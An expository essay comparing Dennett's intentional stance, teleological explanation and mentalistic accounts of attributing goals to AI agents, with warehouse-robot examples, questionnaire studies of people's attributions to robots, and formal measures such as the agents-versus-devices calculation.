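# How to attribute goals to AI agents: the intentional stance, teleological explanation and mentalistic accounts compared

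## What it means to attribute a goal to an AI agent

To attribute a goal to something is to explain or predict its behaviour by an outcome that the behaviour serves. People constantly do this with one another, and also with machines. Suppose the battery light on a robotic vacuum cleaner comes on and the machine turns towards the kitchen. Its owner expects it to go to the docking station there, remembers leaving a bin in front of the station, and moves the bin. Datteri (2026) uses this case in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* to show how much our dealings with robots depend on such expectations. The owner can predict where the machine will go because they have an idea of its goal, even though they have not read its code.

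It is less obvious what justifies the owner in that idea. Philosophers and psychologists have developed three answers. On a mentalistic account, the machine must have something like a wish to recharge. In teleological explanation, it is enough that recharging makes sense of the turn, given where the station is. On the intentional stance, all that counts is that anyone who assumes the machine will behave sensibly will predict it correctly.

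### Agents, goals and policies

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions in an environment over several steps. Some agents learn from reward. A program that learns chess or Go in this way starts with more or less random moves and plays a vast number of games against itself. After each game it receives a numerical reward, say 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make moves that led to wins more likely. Self-play turned both games into search problems, as *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) points out, even though they seem to require reading the opponent's mind.

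Other agents start from a language model, a program that developers train to continue text. Give the model a task in plain words and some tools, meaning commands that it can issue to other software, and it can act as well as answer. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of investment: a language model can describe a trading strategy, whereas an agent can carry out the trades. The tools fix which actions are open to the agent. The goal arrives as a sentence from a user, where the chess program had only a score at the end of each game. (Developers also train many language models with reward, so the two kinds overlap.)

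Many definitions of an agent are narrower than this one. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) reserves the word "agentic" for systems that act on their own to achieve a specified goal without following a script. This includes a system that searches for papers, filters them and summarises the findings, but not ChatGPT alone. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets minimum requirements and then grades agents along five dimensions, including the complexity of their goal-directed behaviour. On that dimension, a system that reorganises part of a warehouse as stock levels change is a basic case. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also grades agents by the complexity of their goals, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, gives autonomous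 goal-pursuit its own heading. These definitions are useful for sorting products, but they don't help us decide when to attribute a goal, because we would have to know that a system pursues a goal before we could call it an agent. The broad definition leaves goals out for that reason.

A goal is the outcome that an action is directed at. The agent need not represent that outcome internally. Datteri remarks that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room within a certain temperature range, and that someone can say so without implying that the thermostat desires it. Beliefs and desires, by contrast, are mental states with content. To believe is to take something to be so, and to desire is to want something to be so. If the vacuum cleaner believes that the station is in the kitchen, for example, it can be wrong.

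Economists and computer scientists have a more exact vocabulary. A utility function *u* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes that the modelled agent prefers. When the agent cannot be sure what an action will lead to, the standard theory scores the action by its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the action makes each of them:

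EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*), summed over the outcomes *o*.

Suppose a robot has to deliver a crate. Early delivery has utility 10, late delivery 7, and getting stuck 0. The long aisle always means late delivery, so it scores 7. The short aisle means early delivery if it is clear and getting stuck if it is not. If the robot puts the chance of a clear aisle at 0.6, the short aisle scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot should take the long aisle. If it puts the chance at 0.8, the short aisle scores 8 and the robot should take that one instead, although its preferences have not changed. In this model, the probabilities serve as beliefs and the utilities as desires.

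A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. "Take the long aisle whenever the chance of a clear short aisle is below 0.7" is a policy, and it follows from the numbers above. But a programmer could write that rule straight into the robot without coding any utilities. Someone watching the robot sees only the behavior the policy produces, and a utility function is one way to interpret that behavior.

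### Three questions about the same sentence

The statement "The robot turned in order to recharge" can raise several different questions. In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, Thellman and Ziemke (2019) criticize research on robots for conflating four: whether it is useful to predict robots by attributing mental states to them, whether robots have minds, whether people think robots have minds, and which mental states people ascribe to them. The last two both concern human psychology, and treating them as one leaves three questions.

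An observer needs a justification for explaining or predicting an action by a goal. One possible justification is that attributing the goal is useful, but this is a demanding test. One can predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it wants the room at 73 degrees and knows that the night was cold, but this adds nothing to the ordinary description of how a thermostat works. Thellman and Ziemke judged in 2019 that researchers had established that people attribute mental states to robots but had hardly begun to measure whether doing so helps.

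Whether the system really has the goal seems to be a separate question. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe someone who opens a door for a colleague. This person may have worked out what the colleague wants or may be acting from habit, and an observer could not tell which, though the two mechanisms are very different. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, set the mechanism aside. An opponent who asks what a chess computer's best move would be, given its goals and information, makes the same prediction whether or not she calls these desires and beliefs, and Dennett thought doubts about whether the computer "really" has them were "misplaced". *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a mathematical treatment of his idea, likewise takes such descriptions to be an optional perspective of the observer, not an inherent property of the system.

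How separate the two questions are, however, depends on the account. If attributing a goal means attributing a desire that causes behaviour, the attribution is false when no such desire exists, so evidence about the machine's internal workings bears directly on whether anyone should make it. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, argues that, on a plausible reading of the terms, it is unclear how people could attribute a mental state to a robot without any commitment to that state being real. If that is right, even an observer who attributes a goal only to predict behaviour takes on some view of what the machine is like.

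How people attribute goals to agents is a question for experiments. People attribute goals and emotions very freely. In Thellman and Ziemke's example, we see Donald Duck as angry with the chipmunks who steal his popcorn, without supposing that he has a mind. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports that people also explain what self-driving cars do by citing purposes. The fact that people readily make these attributions does not justify them. It still matters, because the teleological accounts began as theories of how infants and children understand action, and much of the evidence for them comes from studies of young children. That evidence can show that people manage to explain actions without thinking about mental states, but a further argument is needed to show that their explanations are justified.

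### Two robots in a warehouse

Imagine two warehouse robots, Red and Blue. In the solo case, each works in its own half of the building. Red carries a crate towards a shelf and drives around a pallet that blocks the direct aisle. The next day the pallet is gone, and Red takes the direct aisle. In the shelf case, the robots clear the same shelves, and Red goes to the north end when Blue is at the south end. In the dock case, both batteries are low, only one charging dock is free, and Red speeds up and cuts across Blue's path.

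Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes the difference between the last two cases exactly. A game lists the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff, meaning the utility of the result, for every combination of actions. All players receive the same payoff in a common-payoff game, while in a zero-sum game any gain for one player is an equal loss for the others. The shelf case can be treated as a common-payoff game. The robots clear two shelves if they go to different ones, and one if they go to the same one. Each cell gives Red's payoff first and Blue's second.

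| Shelf case | Blue goes north | Blue goes south |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red goes north | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Red goes south | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the dock case, suppose two lanes lead to the dock and Blue can cover one of them. If Red takes the lane Blue covers, Blue gets the dock; otherwise Red does.

| Dock case | Blue covers east lane | Blue covers west lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red takes east lane | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
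| Red takes west lane | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Red's payoffs follow the same pattern in both tables, since doubling its payoffs in the shelf case and subtracting 3 gives its payoffs in the dock case. In both games Red does best by being where Blue is not, so we need Blue's payoffs to tell whether the two are colleagues or rivals. A real contest for a dock would seldom be purely zero-sum, because a collision would leave both robots stranded. Most real contests mix shared and opposed interests in this way.

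### Two assumptions that sort the accounts

The intentional stance is a strategy for prediction. We treat Red as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation and purpose, and expect it to act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. Red believes that the dock is free and wants to recharge, so we predict that it will head for the dock.

Teleological explanation explains an action by its goal and the facts of the situation, without appealing to beliefs and desires. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) describes a version known as rationality-based teleology, in which a goal explains an action if the action is the most justifiable way to reach the goal that reality allows. For example, Red drove around the pallet because the shelf was on the far side and the pallet stood in the way. *The practical other*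 (Perner, Priewasser and Roessler, 2018) defends reason-based teleology, which also requires that the goal be worth pursuing.

On a mentalistic account, attributing a goal to Red means attributing a desire that, together with Red's beliefs, causes what Red does. Csibra and Gergely contrast this with teleological explanation using two answers to the riddle of why the chicken crossed the road, "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side." The first answer is teleological and explains the crossing by an outcome that comes after it, while the second is mentalistic and explains it by a state of the chicken that comes before it.

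These accounts differ in whether they assume that the agent is rational and whether they assume that it has mental states. Datteri argues that the two assumptions are independent, so an observer can make either without the other.

| Account | Assumes rationality? | Assumes mental states? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional stance | Yes | Yes, as a device for prediction |
| Rationality-based teleology | Yes | No |
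| Causal theory of mind | Not necessarily | Yes, as causes |
| Reason-based teleology | Yes, in a different sense | Depends on the version |

An observer who makes neither assumption can still predict Red by tracing its circuits, but that prediction need not mention a goal.

The entry "not necessarily" is open to dispute. A causal theory of mind can consist only of regularities. For example, Gopnik and Meltzoff, two psychologists quoted by Perner and colleagues, propose that an agent that wants an event and believes an action will cause it will perform that action. Read as a law of behaviour, this leaves open whether the action is sensible. Csibra and Gergely think that people do not really use it that way. On their view, when we are told that the chicken wanted to be on the other side, we check whether the wish would justify crossing the road, not whether the chicken could have crossed without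 it. If they are right, people consider rationality when they give mentalistic explanations, even where the official theory does not mention it.

Reason-based teleology fits the table badly because "yes" means something different in the two teleological rows. Its explanations start from value. For example, it is desirable that you eat and the cafeteria is the best place to get food, and these two facts give you a good reason to go there. You count as rational because you can act for such reasons. Perner and colleagues object that Csibra and Gergely start instead from a general requirement to take the best means to one's goals, without mentioning whether those goals are good.

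The column for mental states is harder to fill in. Pure teleology explains an action by facts about the world, not by the agent's view of them, although an unpleasant feeling of hunger may be one of the facts that make a meal desirable. It fails when the agent is mistaken, because someone who walks to a closed cafeteria has no good reason to go there. To explain that walk, people turn to teleology-in-perspective, which looks for reasons in the agent's own view of the facts and values, and so has to mention the agent's beliefs. *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?* describes pure teleology as a non-mentalistic stage in a child's development and teleology-in-perspective as a later, mentalistic one, so a single theory would fall on both sides of the column.

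The theory fits robots even less well, since it grew out of work on how people understand people. Red does not feel hungry, so if it is desirable for Red to recharge, that is presumably because the warehouse needs a working robot. In the dock case, the warehouse might be served just as well if Blue got there first.

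## The intentional stance: prediction from assumed rationality

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, built his account of belief and desire around observers who only want to predict what an agent will do next. Such an observer can predict Red's next move without deciding whether the warehouse would gain more if Blue got the dock. Dennett started in 1971 with a person playing chess against a computer and trying to guess its next move.

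### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In principle, the player could use physics to predict the machine's reply. She would start from its physical state and trace the effects of her last input through the circuits. Dennett calls this the physical stance. It can predict anything, including malfunctions, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do the calculation. In practice, people use it only for breakdowns, such as predicting that a machine will not answer because it is unplugged.

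She could also read the program. On the design stance, she ignores the physical details, assumes each part does its job, and follows the instructions through to the move. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. We expect it to ring at the time it is set for, and we don't need to know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. These predictions fail when a part breaks.

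In 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict in this way, so the player has to use the intentional stance. She assumes that the program will run as designed and that the design is good, so that the machine will "choose" the most rational move. To work out that move, she needs to know the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces and defence, each with some weight), its constraints (the rules and the position) and its information, which may include facts about her. If the machine has data showing that she cannot see four moves ahead, the most rational move may be one that she would otherwise rule out.

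Dennett admits that such predictions are precarious. The player may be wrong about the machine's goals or information, several moves may be equally good, or she may simply be the weaker player. The last problem has grown since 1971, because chess programs now beat every human and nobody can reliably work out their best move. But Dennett estimates that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen legal moves are worth considering, so a player who cannot identify the best move can still use the stance to rule out most of the others. Even a beginner can predict that the program will not give up its queen for nothing.

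### Red at the dock

In *True Believers*, Dennett gives rules for working out which beliefs and desires a rational agent ought to have. The observer first attributes to the system a belief in every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. In the dock case, Red can tell from its battery meter and cameras that its charge is low and where the dock and Blue are, so the observer attributes those beliefs to it. She leaves out the colour of the dock, which may be just as visible, because Red has no use for it. For desires, she starts with the most basic ones, which for people include survival, food and comfort, and adds desires for whatever the system believes are the best means to them. A robot whose job is to move crates ought to want to keep running, so it ought to want to recharge and therefore to reach the dock before Blue does. She predicts that Red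 will hurry to the dock.

Under these rules, an observer attributes true beliefs by default. A false belief needs a special explanation, and the explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs. Suppose a technician switches the dock off overnight. Red has charged there every day this month, and the map it relies on still lists the dock as working. The observer has grounds to attribute to Red the false belief that the dock works, and she predicts that Red will race Blue to the dock even though it cannot charge either of them.

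Predicting what a system will do can require attributing beliefs and desires to it, not just recording what it usually does. Dennett argued this against behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to predict behaviour from stimuli and trained responses alone. Suppose experimenters train a mouse to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, then move the bar an inch further away. Everyone expects the mouse to take a fifth step, but if it had learned a series of movements, it would jab its nose into empty air. A behaviourist might reply that the mouse has learned to produce an effect, the bar going down. Dennett responds with the example of a man who has learned to press the button under the longer of two pictures. Optical illusions can fool him, which would not happen if he had simply learned to pick the longer picture. The safe prediction is that he will press the button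 under the picture that looks longer, and this depends on what he believes.

### From prediction to belief

All this describes a technique, and someone could use it without holding any view about what beliefs are. Dennett does hold a view, and he reaches it by an argument with three premises:

1. For some systems, the strategy yields a great many predictions, and they are reliable.
2. It works because it picks up patterns in behaviour that are objectively there and that a lower-level description misses.
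3. Having beliefs and desires consists in being predictable in this way.

It follows that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well has beliefs and desires, whether it is a person or a robot.

The evidence for premise 1 is so ordinary that we tend to overlook it. Dennett would bet that, if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. In *True Believers*, we hear Mrs Gardner on the phone telling her husband to buy a bottle of wine on the way home, because he is bringing his boss to dinner. From that, anyone can predict that within an hour a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A physicist would need an enormous amount of information to predict the same thing.

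Premise 2 is Dennett's answer to an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street would not need the intentional stance. It seems, then, that for them we would not be believers, and that belief depends on who is looking. Dennett replies that when a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians could predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But they would miss a real pattern if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

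The word "pattern" needs a definition if this reply is to work, and Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, takes one from the mathematics of data compression. His example is a picture of 900 black or white dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form alternating black and white bars with a few errors, it is cheaper to send the rule and a list of the exceptions. The data contain a real pattern when some description of this sort is shorter than the full record, whether or not anyone has found it:

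length of rule + length of exceptions < length of full record.

If stating the rule takes 100 bits and identifying each wrong dot among the 900 takes 10, a message with 30 wrong dots takes 100 + 30 × 10 = 400 bits, less than half the 900 needed to send every dot individually. With 80 wrong dots, the message takes 900 bits and saves nothing, although a more efficient code for the exceptions would still save some.

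Dennett then applies the definition to a chess player inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a single fixed rule. The whole grid is visible, and anyone who applies the rule can predict it perfectly. Mathematicians have shown that such cells can form a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. An observer who saw only cells would have to calculate trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps, while one who recognised the chess player could work out White's best move and use it to predict which cells would light up next. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might damage the machine, but she would have far less to calculate. Likewise, "it heads for the dock when its battery is low" replaces a month's record of Red's wheel movements.

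Someone can accept both of these premises and still reject premise 3. On a mentalistic account, Red's predictability is evidence that it has desires, much as a rash is evidence of measles, and the evidence could mislead us. The standard objections to Dennett rely on this difference between being predictable and having beliefs.

### Lecterns, lookup tables and bad reasoners

The simplest objection to the intentional stance is that it seems to work on everything, and Dennett raises it himself. Someone could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett replies that this attribution gives us no predictive power we lacked before, because we already knew the lectern would not move and made up a belief and a desire to fit.

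The thermostat is harder to exclude, and Dennett allows it perhaps half a dozen very minimal beliefs. If an engineer connected the same device to a water tank, it would regulate the water level, so nothing in the device itself makes its states about temperature. As the thermostat gains eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, its internal organisation would work in fewer other settings, and its states come to have more definite contents. Dennett thinks we differ from the thermostat enormously, but only in degree.

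*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single physiological mechanism covers all of that behaviour and nothing else, but "it wants food" does, so attributing the desire is justified. By this standard an ordinary thermostat has no desires, because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does. Red is a less clear case because its detours, shortcuts and sprints look very different, but a single route-planning program might produce them all. An engineer could then unify Red's behaviour without mentioning what it wants.

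The philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine to argue against the idea that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence. The machine's programmers have written out and stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever you type, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as yours has and prints the next line. You would predict it best by treating it as a sensible person who understands you, but it only looks up replies. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own. If he is right, we can predict something from the intentional stance even if it has no beliefs.

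An argument in *True Believers* applies to Block's machine, though the paper does not discuss the machine itself. Dennett observes that a small increase in what a system can do tends to multiply its internal complexity, which is known as combinatorial explosion. If there were only 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, a 20-turn conversation could go in 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ ways, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so nobody could build the table. A machine that converses well must therefore produce its replies from compact, reusable principles, and we can infer something about its internal workings from its predictability.

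For narrow tasks, though, people can build the table. Chess programmers have computed the best play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that consults their tables plays these endings flawlessly without searching ahead. We can predict its moves very well by assuming that it wants to win. Block's argument also only requires that the conversation machine be conceivable, since premise 3 is a claim about what belief is. Anyone who holds premise 3 must either call the table a believer or add a condition about how the behaviour is produced, and adding that condition is a step towards a mentalistic account.

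Human reasoning errors raise a different problem. In the Wason selection task, an experimenter lays out four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7, and asks which cards you must turn over to check that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but most people leave out the 7. We still attribute beliefs and desires to these people, and this suggests that the attribution never depended on taking them to be rational. Datteri mentions the task when he describes a debate over whether everyday psychology assumes rationality at all, in which Stephen Stich was one of Dennett's critics.

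Dennett replied that the observer starts by assuming rationality and lowers her estimate of it as the evidence comes in. When a prediction fails, she first asks whether the person missed some information or cares about something else more than she thought. If the failures continue, she can replace a general rule of logic with narrower ones, each covering a subject on which the person does reason correctly. Every such repair makes prediction more cumbersome, and in the end she drops the assumption of rationality and predicts from the design stance, using what she has learned about how this person tends to respond. In *True Believers*, Dennett adds that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have.

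This gives an observer a next step, but many people would object that the self-deceiver has definite beliefs and we just have trouble finding them out. The observer may also explain away every failure by inventing another belief. Dennett thinks the absurdity of the invented beliefs sets a limit. For example, we should give up an interpretation if we can save it only by supposing that a woman mistook the bullets in a gun for chocolates in foil.

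### Instrumentalism or realism?

An instrumentalist about beliefs holds that talk of beliefs is a tool for prediction and need not describe anything real. Datteri reads Dennett this way, quoting his 1978 description of beliefs and desires as "idealised fictions" in a calculus for predicting action. Dennett's 1971 paper also encourages this reading, because it treats the choice of stance as a practical matter that is neither right nor wrong in itself.

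In 1981 Dennett wrote that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective matter. In *Real Patterns* he compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody will find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but statements about where it lies can be true or false, and engineers rely on them. He calls his position mild realism. It is weaker than the realism of Jerry Fodor, who holds that beliefs are real only if they match structures in the brain, and stronger than the view of Richard Rorty, who holds that the pattern we describe as belief exists only for the observer.

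Dennett's realism is mild in that it allows two competing interpretations of the same person to both describe real patterns. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who each assign beliefs and desires to a woman named Ella. Their interpretations mostly agree and predict her about equally well, but they sometimes make different predictions, even about the decisions that matter most to her. Sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones, in no order that either could learn from, and each treats the misses as noise. Dennett holds that no deeper fact has to settle which interpretation describes what Ella really believes.

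At the end of the paper, Dennett declines to say whether his view is a sort of instrumentalism or realism. Thirty years later, Millhouse (2021) still found it unclear how far the account commits anyone to realism, and proposed a stricter criterion. The criterion is based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern, and the pattern counts as well established if a short computer program could interpret the system that way.

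Dennett is a realist about the patterns, but he does not require each belief to correspond to something inside the system. On his view, "Red wants to recharge" can be true, and we test this by checking the predictions that follow from it. Reading Red's code might explain why those predictions succeed, but it could not show that Red's real desires are different, because on his account Red has no desires beyond the ones that successfully predict its behavior.

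### What "rational" leaves open

An observer who takes the intentional stance expects an agent to choose the most rational action, which is of little use until she knows what makes an action rational. Suppose that Red can either cut across Blue's path or wait. If it cuts across, it will either charge at once, with utility 10, or collide with Blue, with utility 0. If it waits, it will charge later, with utility 4. Red puts the chance of a collision at 0.1, so cutting across has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and an agent that maximises expected utility cuts across. A more cautious agent might compare the worst outcomes, which are 0 for cutting across and 4 for waiting, and wait. Both agents have the same beliefs and desires, and decision theorists have studied both rules. An observer who knows only that Red is rational cannot tell which rule it will follow.

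Assuming Red is less rational doesn't help her, because neither rule is a lapse in rationality. And if she predicts that Red will cut across but it waits, she can't tell whether she was wrong about its beliefs, its desires or its standard of rationality.

Dennett deliberately left rationality undefined. "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say," he wrote, as quoted by Datteri. He ruled out defining it as logical consistency or as believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. He also saw that other fields use more exact notions. In his 1971 paper, Dennett classes game theory as an intentional theory and explains its success with human subjects by saying that evolution has designed people well as game players. But he never adopted decision theory's definition. Even that definition would not be enough, Datteri points out, because the observer would still have to specify which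 actions are available and how to calculate their consequences and utilities. These choices are explicit in mathematical versions of the stance. Until someone makes them, two people can take the intentional stance towards the same robot and expect different behaviour from it.

### Do people take this stance towards robots?

Psychologists and roboticists have tried to measure how readily people adopt the intentional stance towards machines. The best-known instrument is the InStance questionnaire, which Marchesi and colleagues published in 2019. As Datteri describes it, participants see 34 invented scenarios with iCub, a humanoid robot, each told in three photographs. For each scenario, they use a slider to choose between a description in mental terms and one without them. In one scenario, iCub leans over while its human opponent in a card game is looking away. The mental description is that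 iCub was trying to cheat by looking at the cards, and the alternative is that it was unbalanced for a moment. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully mentalistic, and a person's score is the average over the scenarios. The scenarios appear in random order, with the mental description on the left in half of them.

Later experiments, many of them using this questionnaire, tested what makes people more likely to choose mental descriptions. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, cite several in which people became more likely to adopt the stance when they believed they were sharing an experience with the robot, when they encountered morally themed stories about robots, or when experimenters presented a task as a collaboration.

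People can prefer the intentional stance even for a machine that doesn't look human. Datteri reports a 2007 experiment in which Terada and colleagues described all three stances to participants and asked which they preferred for a motorised wheelchair. They preferred the intentional stance when the wheelchair reacted to events, but not when it moved in a fixed cycle. To induce the stance and measure its effects, Wiese and colleagues told some participants that a human controlled a robotic face and told others that an algorithm did. The direction of the robot's gaze affected people's attention more strongly in the conditions meant to induce the stance.

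Datteri argues that these studies measure only half of the intentional stance. Taking the stance means assuming that an agent is rational as well as that it has mental states, but the questions cover only mental states. Of three participants who choose "trying to cheat", one may expect iCub to cheat intelligently, another may expect it to cheat badly and lean over at the worst moment, and the third may suppose only that it leans towards the cards whenever the opponent looks away. All three would move the slider to the same place, but they would expect different behaviour in the next game.

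The argument requires the two assumptions to be independent, and Datteri gives an example of each without the other. His example of assuming rationality without mental states is rational analysis, a method of the psychologist John Anderson. The analyst specifies a system's goal, models the environment as far as the system has access to it, assumes some limits on its computing power and derives the best behaviour under those conditions, without mentioning beliefs or desires. His example of assuming mental states without rationality is someone who thinks that a robotic vacuum cleaner turns towards a room whenever it wants to recharge and believes that its station is there. This person attributes a belief and a desire to the machine but treats their connection with its behaviour as a plain regularity. They could just as well think that under certain conditions the machine spins round once and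 stops, which nobody would predict by asking what it is rational to do.

Datteri also doubts that the questionnaire cleanly separates mental from non-mental descriptions. One of its supposedly mechanical options is that iCub tracked a girl's hand movements. But tracking arguably requires an internal representation that changes as the hand moves, which is already close to a mental state. To measure whether people assume rationality, which the questionnaire leaves out, he suggests adapting a test that Gergely and colleagues devised in 1995 to check whether infants expect a moving ball to take the shortest open path. This definition of rationality is narrow but exact enough to test.

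The questionnaire scores are weak evidence that people use Dennett's strategy to predict what a robot will do, because they don't show whether people assume the robot is rational. People may still assume this, as someone who moves a bin away from a docking station probably does.

Pisaneschi and colleagues plan to test whether the wording of a robot's reports alone changes what people attribute to it. On their platform, a simulated wheeled robot drives around a bookshop and a small house while a language model reports what it is doing in mentalistic, teleological or mechanistic terms. As the robot heads for the shelf of wellness books, a mentalistic report might be that it believes it knows where it is going. A teleological report would give the goal and function of its movement, and a mechanistic one would give a velocity command. They would show people a video of one journey with different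 reports, or with none. So far they have published only sample dialogues and no data from participants.

The dialogues suggest that the reports differ in accuracy as well as vocabulary, so comparing them will need some care. When a user sends the robot to the bed, the mentalistic version describes a cosy spot where it can rest and recharge, though the user had said nothing about resting. In the mechanistic version, the first "velocity" the robot prints on its way to the wellness shelf has the same numbers as the shelf's coordinates, so the language model seems to have made up something that sounded mechanical. The model also chooses the robot's actions, and the current vocabulary is one of its inputs, so experimenters would have to attach all three reports to a single recording to be sure that the behaviour was the same.

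Pisaneschi and colleagues pair the teleological wording with the design stance. The two match only loosely, because one can say that Red drove around the pallet in order to reach the shelf without knowing anything about how engineers designed Red.

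## Formal measures of goals attributed from behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance leaves open what counts as rational, which goals to consider, and which alternative description of a system a goal-based description must outperform. An observer has to settle all three to use the stance in calculations. Since 2018, several groups have done so for an agent acting alone. Their choices differ, and heavily affect how many systems turn out to have goals.

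### Agents and devices

Dennett dismissed the lectern's "desire" to stay put because it predicts nothing that we did not already know. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this kind of test into a calculation. An observer describes a system as a device by giving a rule from its inputs to its outputs, and as an agent by naming something that it optimises. She can describe any system in both ways, but one description is often much shorter. If she says that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground", she still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which she could derive directly from Newton's laws. For a thermostat the two descriptions are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, contains a network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. Describing that network as a device takes a huge list of numbers, which is far longer than "it wants to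 win at Go".

The observer starts with even odds and works out how probable the system's actions would be under each description. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)].

Each probability on the right is a weighted average, over all the goals she considers or over all the rules.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its last move and to what is in the cell in front of it. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or more than 10¹⁴, possible rules. An agent knows the whole map, wants to reach one of the balloons, and takes a best step towards it except for occasional slips. The numbers below are negative logarithms of the probability of each path under each description, so a lower number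 means a better description.

| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for magenta, then turns to green | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The two numbers for the magenta path differ by 6.85, which means odds of e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, in favour of an agent. The clumsy path to the blue balloon is even stronger evidence, because the balloon is hard to reach and few rules would have led there. A system can therefore be far from optimal and still count as an agent.

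The classification of the path from magenta to green depends heavily on the observer's assumptions. The figure of 30.3 applies if she assumes that agents sometimes change goals. If she assumes one goal for the whole path, the figure rises to 92.1, and she classifies the same triangle as a device. The calculation gives the random path a 0.92 probability of being a device, but only because there is no third option. Both descriptions fit that path poorly, and the device description fits slightly better.

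In principle the observer could consider every rule that a computer can follow, and give each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight. But a computer program can contain a planner. She can therefore describe any agent as a device by adding a fixed number of bits for the planner, which makes the two kinds of description harder to tell apart. Orseau and colleagues suggest also reducing each device's weight according to its computing time. That creates the opposite problem, since agents' planning time is not penalised and everything may start to look like an agent, so they propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate. No fact about the triangle determines how large that penalty should be, and they accept this, calling their definition of agency "relative" in the paper's subtitle.

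### A goal for every policy

Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals and assumed that an agent knows its map. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* drops both restrictions. It assumes an observer who knows a system's entire policy, including what the system would do in situations that never arise. To interpret the system, the observer invents a "teleo-environment" that receives the system's actions and returns what its sensors detect, along with a success signal that the system may not be able to see. The policy fits the teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding in it at least once. The teleo-environment need not resemble the real environment. It represents the system's beliefs about the world and its goal together, as a single object.

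Every system fits such an interpretation, not only agents. If success is impossible whatever the system does, for example, all policies are equally good and so all are optimal. A more surprising theorem is that for every deterministic policy (one that never chooses at random), there is a teleo-environment in which that policy alone is optimal. The proof builds an environment in which the first departure from the policy destroys all chance of success. Applied to Red, this means attributing to it the belief that it will fail forever unless it makes exactly the turns it makes, which is consistent but as useless as the attribution to the lectern.

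The problem with testing only whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some goal is that every deterministic program would pass. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by asking whether the goal gives a simpler description of the behaviour, but the result then depends entirely on how they measure simplicity. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* offers no ranking of descriptions and lists this as a crucial missing component.

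The framework does cover how beliefs and goals interact over time. Suppose Red has to get a spare part to a workshop and carries two. It sends the first down a chute that works nine times in ten, but it cannot see whether the part arrived. If it did, the staff wait at the east door, and otherwise they wait at the west door. Red has time to take the second part to only one door. The staff are probably at the east door, but Red should go west, because the workshop needs the second part only if the first got stuck.

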